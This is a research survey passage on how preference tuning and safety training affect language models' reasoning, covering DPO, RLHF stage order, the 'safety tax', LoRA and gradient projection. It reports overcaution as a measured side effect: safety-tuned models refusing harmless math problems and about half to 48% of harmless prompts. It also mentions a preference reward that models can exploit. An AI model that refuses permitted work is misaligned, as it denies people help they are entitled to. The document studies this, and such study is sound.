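A loss that developers notice after preference tuning sometimes began in an earlier training stage. Hugging Face tuned *SmolLM3* (2025), a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters, using a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimization. The model then did better on tests of mathematics, science and programming but worse on tests with long documents, including the RULER benchmark. Hugging Face traced this loss to a stage before SFT, in which the model had trained on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The preference data may have added to the problem, because its examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens.

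Hugging Face repaired the loss by averaging weights, as Lin and colleagues had done for RLHF. The team first averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of the model), then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long documents well, giving the tuned weights 0.9 and the earlier ones 0.1. This restored the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Lin and colleagues had recommended a weight of only 0.2 for the tuned model, so the best mixture varies with the model and the kind of loss.

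SmolLM3's preference pairs for reasoning mode were built without human judgments, using answers from Qwen3-32B as the preferred ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. The larger model is more often right, so such pairs can teach correct reasoning along with style. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar approach called delta learning, which pairs answers from stronger and weaker models. Olmo 3's preference stage comes between SFT and reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter thinking model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the three stages used about 2.3 million worked solutions, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts with checkable answers. The institute released a checkpoint after each stage, so other researchers can measure what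 each stage changed. But a gain from pairs like these is weak evidence about the effect of human preferences, because the training resembles learning from a stronger model.

In the successor to NVIDIA's first pipeline, rewards that a program can check were also a source of losses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, found that some RLVR shortened the model's working and made its output less varied, which could lower its mathematics scores. To recover such losses they used distillation, in which one model learns from another. For each area they chose a strong earlier checkpoint as the teacher. The model being trained writes an answer y, and each token y_t earns

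$$a_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where s_t is the prompt and the answer so far. The value is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the model does, and training then makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. Every token earns its own value, so the model gets much more detailed feedback than from a single reward for the whole answer.

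The teacher for mathematics was the model after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. In a run with only mathematics problems, distillation raised the 2025 AIME score from 89.9 to the teacher's level of 92.0 within 30 steps. The model had therefore probably lost about two points in the two stages between SFT and distillation, which used no preference reward and trained it to follow instructions, answer science questions and use tools.

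### The order of stages

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* originally put training on mathematics and programming before RLHF. After RLHF was moved to the front, the mathematics stage started from a stronger model and needed far fewer steps. Swapping RLHF with the instruction-following stage gave much worse results.

Three months later, Yang and colleagues put instruction-following training before RLHF instead. Instruction training could lower Arena-Hard scores, while their new version of RLHF had almost no effect on instruction following, so they ran RLHF second to recover the lost scores. The new RLHF used a reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring them, lasted only about 30 steps, and included a KL penalty, which the earlier pipeline had left out. They conclude that no single order is best for every model.

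Chang and colleagues put RLHF last for a different reason. They considered the preference reward the easiest of their rewards to exploit, and putting it last limits how long the model trains on it. They also point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights.

Any harm from RLHF remains in the released model if RLHF comes last, but if it comes first, later training on mathematics can repair the harm, so the finished model's score is weak evidence of RLHF's effect. None of these teams published scores for one model trained in both orders on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the order and how much from the reward models and prompts.

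## What safety training does to reasoning

Unlike preference tuning, safety training mostly teaches a model to imitate examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safe answer. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, lists "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" among the model's post-training data. Such data do not rank a pleasant wrong calculation above a correct one, so a loss of mathematical skill after safety training needs a different explanation. Some of the losses are also far larger than the one or two points at issue in Qwen3.

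### The "Safety Tax" experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three public reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and measured how much reasoning ability they lost. The models, s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, each have 32 billion parameters and are built on the same Qwen chat model. The training was SFT on all of each model's weights, with five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

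The team compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and depends on the request. To measure harm, the team sent each model 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection, and used another model to count the harmful answers. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B in percent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 math problems.

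| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell 30.9 points, to below the original chat model's. For the other two models, the team reported only GPQA. After DirectRefusal, the DeepSeek model's score fell 15.16 points, from 55.56 to 40.40, which is exactly the chat model's score. LIMO-32B's fell 14.64 points, from 49.49 to 34.85. If the test was the usual 198-question version, the models answered 30 and 29 fewer questions correctly, too many to attribute to chance.

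SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.08 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model can apparently lose accuracy without becoming safer, which suggests that the training itself causes the loss, not the habit of refusing.

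Huang and colleagues did not train a control model on 1,000 short answers to harmless requests, so their results can't show whether the harmful subject matter had any effect. They also used only SFT and caution that reinforcement learning might give different results.

### Two proposed causes

One explanation is that short refusals teach the model to stop reasoning. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence thought, and a model could learn to think that briefly about everything. This could greatly reduce its performance, since Qwen3-32B scored about 50 points lower on the AIME when it didn't reason first.

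The other explanation is that the examples pull the model away from its own style. Another model or a person usually writes the safety answers, so training the model to imitate them raises the probability of text it was unlikely to produce. Huang and colleagues suggested this after finding that the DeepSeek model lost little reasoning ability when trained on SafeChain, whose answers came from a larger model in the same DeepSeek-R1 family.

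In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the second explanation by having s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, rewrite its own safety training data. The model restated the reasoning and the answer from each example in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then ran SFT on the original examples and on the rewritten ones, using the same settings.

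Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows both figures after training on each of three safety datasets. The reasoning in R1-ACT examples follows three fixed steps, while STAR-1 examples contain longer reasoning about a written safety policy.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
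|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, over half of the loss from R1-ACT and a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. In a run with s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the average from 68.4 to 47.0, while the rewritten version lowered it only to 60.1. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were.

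These results fit the style explanation but do not rule out others. When the model put DirectRefusal's one fixed sentence into its own words, it probably also produced longer and more varied reasoning, so the large gain could come from either the style or the added reasoning. STAR-1 already had full reasoning, and rewriting it gained only 3.4 points. But R1-ACT also includes reasoning and still did almost as much damage as DirectRefusal. Both use a rigid template, which may matter more than length or authorship.

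Xie and colleagues also found that the more a tuned model's answers to MATH-500 problems differed from the original model's, the lower its accuracy. That correlation is weaker evidence, because a model that has stopped solving problems will write different answers, whatever the cause.

Some of the measured loss may reflect refusals and unusable answers rather than weaker reasoning. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 10%, so it must often have given no usable answer. The models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question" in reply to harmless prompts. The original model refused none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, while the DirectRefusal model refused about half. Xie and colleagues think these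 phrases also explain why the tuned model's answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original's. If so, the tuned model lost some points by refusing problems it could still solve.

### The same refusals with a smaller change

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed the training method. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adds a correction to it:

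$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small r leaves few numbers to train. α sets the size of the correction. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, but with r = 1 the correction has 10,000 trainable numbers and can change the matrix in only one direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in roughly 40 to 100 directions.

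Xue and Mirzasoleiman safety-trained three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using both full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, and tested them on the AIME, GPQA and two programming benchmarks. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on the AIME. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, treating safety as a separate domain that a model can learn in a small set of added weights.

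Most of the damage disappeared when training could change less of the model, even though the examples were just as short and foreign in style. This is the best evidence against the idea that short refusals inevitably teach a model to stop reasoning.

LoRA does not always work well. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples with a memory-saving form of LoRA, the model kept its reasoning ability but became no safer. With the rewritten examples, the same method raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA lost its advantage on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They explain this with a theory in which LoRA protects only abilities that depend on many directions in the weights.

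### Rewards in place of imitation

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. After a short SFT stage on 100 prompts, the model wrote its own answers to harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored them. The reward was the sum of four scores: whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer offered useful advice. These rewards are less exact than the program checks in RLVR because a language model assigns them using written guidelines, though the paper calls them verifiable.

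The team also mixed in mathematics, programming and general problems, and corrected the safety updates when they conflicted with those problems. At each step, the method computes one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a small step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

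Suppose the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so the safety update would work against reasoning. Removing the part of g_s that opposes g_r leaves (0, 1), which no longer does. This protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps and for the kinds of problem in the data mix.

The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It compares SAVeR² with imitation of STAR-1 examples and with reinforcement learning that used a single safety reward.

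| Model size | Before | STAR-1 imitation | One safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 43.45 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 61.46 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 68.70 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score by 0.68 points and raised the other two models' averages. Safety improved greatly, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rising from 44.03 to 92.80. However, that model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a much larger drop than the one in its reasoning average.

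Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement. With a single safety reward, it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning performance almost as much as imitation did, though it reduced the largest model's much less. Without the mathematics, programming and general problems in SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score dropped further, to 30.13, and its MATH-500 score was 90.60, compared with 93.06 for the full method and 92.80 before training. But these problems also give the model extra practice, which may have offset a real loss. Training a model on them without any safety data would show how much the practice helps.

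### Projecting away the conflict

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used a related correction without large amounts of extra data. They computed gradients on about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and updated these gradients regularly during training. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those gradients, the safety gradient g becomes

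$$\tilde g=g-U(U^{\top}g).$$

This method removes everything the safety gradient has in common with the reference gradients, so a small step should leave performance on the reference examples almost unchanged. SAVeR² removes only the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reference gradients.

The team tested the method on two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples.

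| Model and test | Before | SFT and DPO | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| Llama, IFEval | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| Llama, GPQA | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| Llama, MMLU | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |

Most of the tax fell on instruction following, and projection removed nearly all of it for Qwen and a little over half for Llama. Projection did little for Qwen's GPQA score and made its MMLU score worse. This suggests that the method mainly protects what its reference examples cover, so a developer who wanted to protect long calculations would need to include examples of them. The team describes interference between gradients as only one source of the tax. LoRA did badly, lowering Qwen's IFEval score to 29.39, which agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding about ordinary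 models.

### Released models with and without safety training

OpenAI tests "pre-mitigation" versions of its models, which skipped safety training, to see how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, and it has published some comparisons with the finished models. The *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) describes one such version as "not trained with safety refusals". On MMLU questions in 14 languages, it averaged 79.6% and the safety-trained version 79.5%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the safety-trained version did better, with 23% against 18%. The *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that both versions of o1-preview solved 41.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

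OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, from February 2025, gives scores for a model that searches the web and writes reports, with and without safety training. Both versions scored 90% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. On questions about virology experiments, the score was 62% without safety training and 55% with it. Refusals may account for some of that gap, since the subject is close to what the model learned to refuse. On detailed questions about making biological weapons, the safety-trained version scored zero because it refused to answer.

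OpenAI trained these models to reason about its safety policies, which it calls deliberative alignment, so the results don't show how training on stock refusals would have affected them. There seem to be no published scores for matched versions of any model on competition mathematics or exact procedures, and none for a 2026 model on general reasoning. Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which aren't trained to refuse harmful requests. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* compares some of them with the released Claude models, but it examines behavior such as refusals and flattery.

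Several methods have made a model much safer with almost no loss in its reasoning scores, so the goal of safety is not itself incompatible with reasoning. The large drop that Huang and colleagues measured therefore came mainly from how the models learned safety, by imitating stock text with every weight free to change. The goal itself does require a model to withhold the answers that developers don't want it to give, and in practice the model also withholds some harmless ones. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model in the SAVeR² experiments refused about 5% of harmless requests on three tests of excessive refusal. Afterwards it refused 48%, and adding harmless requests to the training lowered this only to 22%.

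## How preference losses can damage step-by-step calculation

SFT, the method behind the largest safety tax, raises the probability of the answers it trains on. DPO doesn't always do this, because its loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If that answer is a correct calculation, the model may get worse at calculating.

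### From the RLHF solution to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best model π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. DPO then replaces π\* with π, the model in training, and makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, this means minimizing

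$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}.$$

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls m the preference margin. Training can change the loss only through m, which grows just as much when the rejected answer becomes less likely as when the chosen one becomes more likely.

Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is −log(1/2), or 0.693. Training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen (correct) answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. The margin is now −2 − (−12) = 10, so βm = 1 and the loss is 0.313. The loss has more than halved, even though the probability of the correct answer has fallen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

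A low loss doesn't even guarantee that the model prefers the chosen answer, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. With β = 0.1 and a true reward difference of 1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model favored the rejected answer by a larger factor, the trained model still favors it. Such ratios can easily arise when one answer is much longer than the other, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

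### Where the probability goes

When training makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests using preference pairs, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

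The gradient shows how this can happen. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻) fastest. DPO moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, so a small step changes the log-probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

$$\lVert g^{+}\rVert^{2}-\langle g^{+},g^{-}\rangle.$$

If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (1.5, 1), this equals 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the chosen answer becomes less likely. The same calculation for the rejected answer gives 1.5 − 3.25 = −1.75. The margin grows by 1.25 even though both answers become less likely. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score of much the same form from the model's internal representations of the two answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term for the chosen answers.

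Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good. A mathematics problem has many correct write-ups, so one of them can become less likely while the model's accuracy rises. A drop in probability is therefore a warning sign, but only an accuracy test can show whether the model calculates worse.

### Solutions that differ in one digit

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues gave an early description of the problem for mathematics, analyzing answers that differ by a single token. Razin and colleagues later found more generally that the chosen answer tends to lose more probability the more it resembles the rejected one.

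Suppose the correct solution contains "4 × 12 = 48", the rejected one contains "4 × 12 = 46", and the wording is otherwise the same. Everything before the wrong digit has the same probability in both solutions and cancels out of the margin, so the loss doesn't prevent that probability from falling. At the digit, training correctly favors 8 over 6. After the digit, training raises the probability of the remaining words when they follow 48 and lowers it when they follow 46. Because the two contexts are almost identical, lowering the probability of these words after 46 can also lower it after 48.

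*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that it is also hard to create a large margin when the two solutions differ by only one token. Suppose the reference model gives the right digit a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.01. The model has learned the digit, but the margin m is only 4.3. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βm), which sets the strength of each update, is still 79% of its starting value. Training therefore keeps pushing the two solutions apart even though there is little left to learn from them.

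The Bradley–Terry model adds to the difficulty because it assumes that people sometimes choose the worse answer. When a program labels solutions as right or wrong, the right one always wins. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that this certainty implies an infinite reward difference, so the ideal model gives the wrong solution zero probability whatever the value of β. DPO's KL penalty then no longer limits how far training suppresses the wrong solution, including its many correct steps.

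Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Smaug* introduced DPO-Positive, which adds a term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answer from becoming less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano et al., 2026) replaced the loss with one designed to stop the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers from approaching zero. *C2-DPO* (Asadi et al., 2026) constrained how much probability can move.

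### Plain DPO on mathematics problems

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how plain DPO affected four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on mathematics. They took problems from the training sets of GSM8K and the harder MATH, and sampled 32 solutions to each problem. From these they selected four correct and four incorrect solutions, and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after plain DPO. AddSub has 395 word problems that require only addition and subtraction.

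| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 → 70.7 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 86.6 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 → 62.3 | 32.6 → 23.4 | 88.4 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 → 87.3 | 51.7 → 51.7 | 87.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 → 27.3 | 53.9 → 20.0 | 92.7 → 25.6 |

On GSM8K, the results range from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 61.0. The paper calls DPO unstable but gives no cause for the Qwen model's collapse. A weak starting point doesn't explain it, since the Qwen model had the highest scores of the four before training. It then lost between 63% and 72% of its accuracy on each of the three tests, including the easiest. This looks more like a general breakdown, perhaps into unusable text, than a loss of difficult reasoning in particular. The paper doesn't include sample answers from the failed model or the probabilities it assigned to the chosen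 solutions, either of which would help settle the question.

Step-DPO, another method in the same comparison, keeps the DPO loss but compares only the first wrong step with a correct alternative, and puts the earlier, correct steps in the prompt. The Qwen model trained this way scored 88.4 on GSM8K, so the loss function alone does not ruin the model. Applying it to whole solutions is riskier, because the loss then lowers the probability of every correct step in a rejected solution along with the error.

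Xu and colleagues' own method trains on whole solutions but weights each step by a score for how likely it is to be correct. The Qwen model reached 89.3 with this method. They say the weights direct training toward the steps that matter, but at the setting they used, no step can receive more than about 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. The weights also add up to one for each solution. Plain DPO instead gives every step full weight, so a long wrong solution can affect training much more than a short correct one. Removing that imbalance may have helped the Qwen model as much as the step scores did.

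These results show that plain DPO can destroy a model's arithmetic, but they are weak evidence about how often it does. Plain DPO was the baseline that the new method was meant to beat, and the paper reports its results for only one value of β. A developer who saw GSM8K accuracy fall by 61 points would change the settings or discard the model.

### Stronger training and lasting loss

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) varied β to see whether a model's abilities decline gradually or suddenly. He trained three 7-billion-parameter base models with DPO, using 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 and 200 training steps for each. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, although in the RLHF objective a larger β keeps the ideal model closer to the reference. The tests compare the log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers, and a positive score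 means the model favors the correct ones.

For Mistral-7B, the average score on three logic questions was −0.40 at the lowest β. It rose to 0.16 at β = 0.008, dropped to −0.06 at 0.009, returned to 0.15 at 0.012 and was −0.38 at 0.1. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition, a sudden change within a narrow range. But these scores are close to zero, and repeating a run with a different random seed could change their sign. The arithmetic score, also from three questions, varied only between 2.34 and 2.81 across all values of β.

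In LLaMA-2-7B, the DPO margin and the logic score correlated at −0.91 across the 13 settings. A developer who chose the version with the largest margin would therefore have chosen one of the worst at these logic questions. This is a reason not to judge training by its own loss, though three questions are too few to establish a general decline in reasoning.

Pollanen also tested whether the damage lasts. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Across five seeds, the average logic score was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second. Pollanen attributes the difference to the early exposure to a higher β, but the second group also trained for twice as long. A control group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. *Capability Traps in DPO*, a 2026 paper on a very similar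 experiment, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting. That finding would be more relevant to calculation than the logic scores, if the models it compares trained for equally long.

### What a comparison leaves out

The problems described so far come from the loss and how training minimizes it. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that preferences would be a poor guide to reasoning even with unlimited, error-free data and a perfect algorithm, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

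Suppose a model can solve problems directly or with careful checking, and can't tell in advance which problems need checking. The direct method solves eight problems out of ten, and the careful one solves all ten but is tedious to read. Labelers prefer the direct answer when both are right and the careful answer on the other two problems. The direct method wins 80% of the comparisons, so preference training favors it, even though a program that checks answers would score the careful method higher, 10 to 8.

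Zhao and colleagues treat this as an election, with problems as voters and the model's strategies as candidates. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by rank. Careful checking is a compromise candidate, acceptable to every voter but ranked first by few. Their main theorem is that, for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from preferences alone, the trained model falls short of the best achievable result on some goal. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

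The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish that this case arises in mathematics. To connect it with reasoning, Zhao and colleagues generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and logic questions. One answer in each pair included backtracking, or going back to reconsider an earlier step. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between the answers as a human labeler would, once with the instructions written for InstructGPT's labelers and once with minimal ones. With both sets of instructions, it chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The test used a language model in place of human labelers, and because both answers were always correct, it could not show whether the model would prefer a shorter wrong answer to a longer correct one.

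The argument is weaker for pipelines like NVIDIA's, where the reward model usually receives only the final answer. A labeler or reward model that isn't shown the working can't penalize backtracking directly. Zhao and colleagues also show that adding a small number of actual scores to the comparisons can remove most of the theoretical loss. RLVR provides such scores for problems with checkable answers, so the limit matters most for tasks that a program can't grade.

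### Length and style against correctness

Labelers can also prefer wrong answers if they reward style more reliably than correctness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that labelers choose one over the other.

Suppose labelers notice a calculation error in one pair out of five and otherwise choose at random. They then prefer the correct answer 60% of the time, so correctness adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, to an answer's score. Suppose they also prefer the longer of two equally correct answers 70% of the time, so length adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If the two effects add, a long wrong answer scores 0.44 points higher than a short correct one, even if no labeler prefers wrong answers. With β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the odds of the long wrong answer against the short correct one by e^4.42, or about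 83. DPO has the same ideal solution on the same data, so omitting the reward model doesn't remove the bias.

Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, cite evidence that such judges respond to superficial formatting, and warn that fluent, confident text can hide small errors. The choice of judge can determine whether preference tuning appears to help. Qu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade several public versions of Llama 3 on Arena-Hard. The version with only SFT scored 26.4% and the one with DPO scored 16.3%, although DPO had raised scores on two other chat tests. Some of the gains from preference tuning may therefore come from a style that only some judges reward.

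Training a model to prefer short answers can also harm its reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning declined under both DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, when the shorter solution was always the chosen one. It attributes the decline to the tendency of the chosen and rejected solutions' probabilities to rise or fall together.

### Pairs that improve calculation

In other experiments, the same DPO loss has made models better at mathematics. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built rejected answers by replacing the digits in correct solution steps with random ones. The accuracy of Falcon2-11B, a base model, on GSM8K rose from 54.66% to 55.43% after SFT and to 58.91% after DPO, even though the paired texts differed only in their numbers, which looks like the dangerous case. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions they had not used in this training, accuracy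 started at 31.50%, dipped slightly after SFT and rose to 35.04% after DPO.

Each of *PORT*'s pairs covers a single step, with the earlier steps in the prompt, so a rejected answer contains little correct reasoning for training to suppress. The kind of error also mattered. When Lahlou and colleagues took the rejected steps from Gemma-2B, a weaker model, and scrambled their digits too, GSM8K accuracy fell to 53.68%. It fell to 51.40% with three such steps for each correct one. Those steps also differ from the correct ones in wording, so the model may have learned to avoid their style rather than their errors.

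Lu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs, this time with whole solutions. The first randomly paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that reached a wrong one. The second used an automatic checker to find wrong solutions that were nearly right, and gave more weight to the pairs rated most informative. In one example, the rejected solution correctly works out a discounted price of $10.80 but then uses the original $12 to calculate the change. The table shows percent accuracy for three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 after DPO, averaged over several runs.

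| Starting model and test | Before | Random pairs | Checked near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model, GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| General chat model, MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| After further SFT on mathematics, GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| After further SFT on mathematics, MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Specialist mathematics model, GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Specialist mathematics model, MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

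Random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by about one point each time, while checked near-misses raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a final answer is a noisy label on hard problems, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning or miss it through one slip after sound reasoning. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of pairs from that of the extra weighting. Near-misses are the kind of similar pairs that should cause displacement, yet accuracy rose, so either the chosen solutions did not lose much probability or what they lost went to other correct solutions.

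These experiments used preferences about mathematics. Qu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, which is closer to the usual purpose of preference tuning. They started from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B base models, applied SFT on chat conversations, and then compared DPO with several variants. Their method, LSC-DPO, adjusts β during training to keep βm near a target, so that the updates neither fade too early nor stay too strong. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

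| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.20 | 82.18 |
| DPO | 54.97 | 84.46 |
| LSC-DPO | 53.98 | 84.53 |
| R-DPO | 39.58 | 84.23 |
| ORPO | 44.35 | 67.48 |

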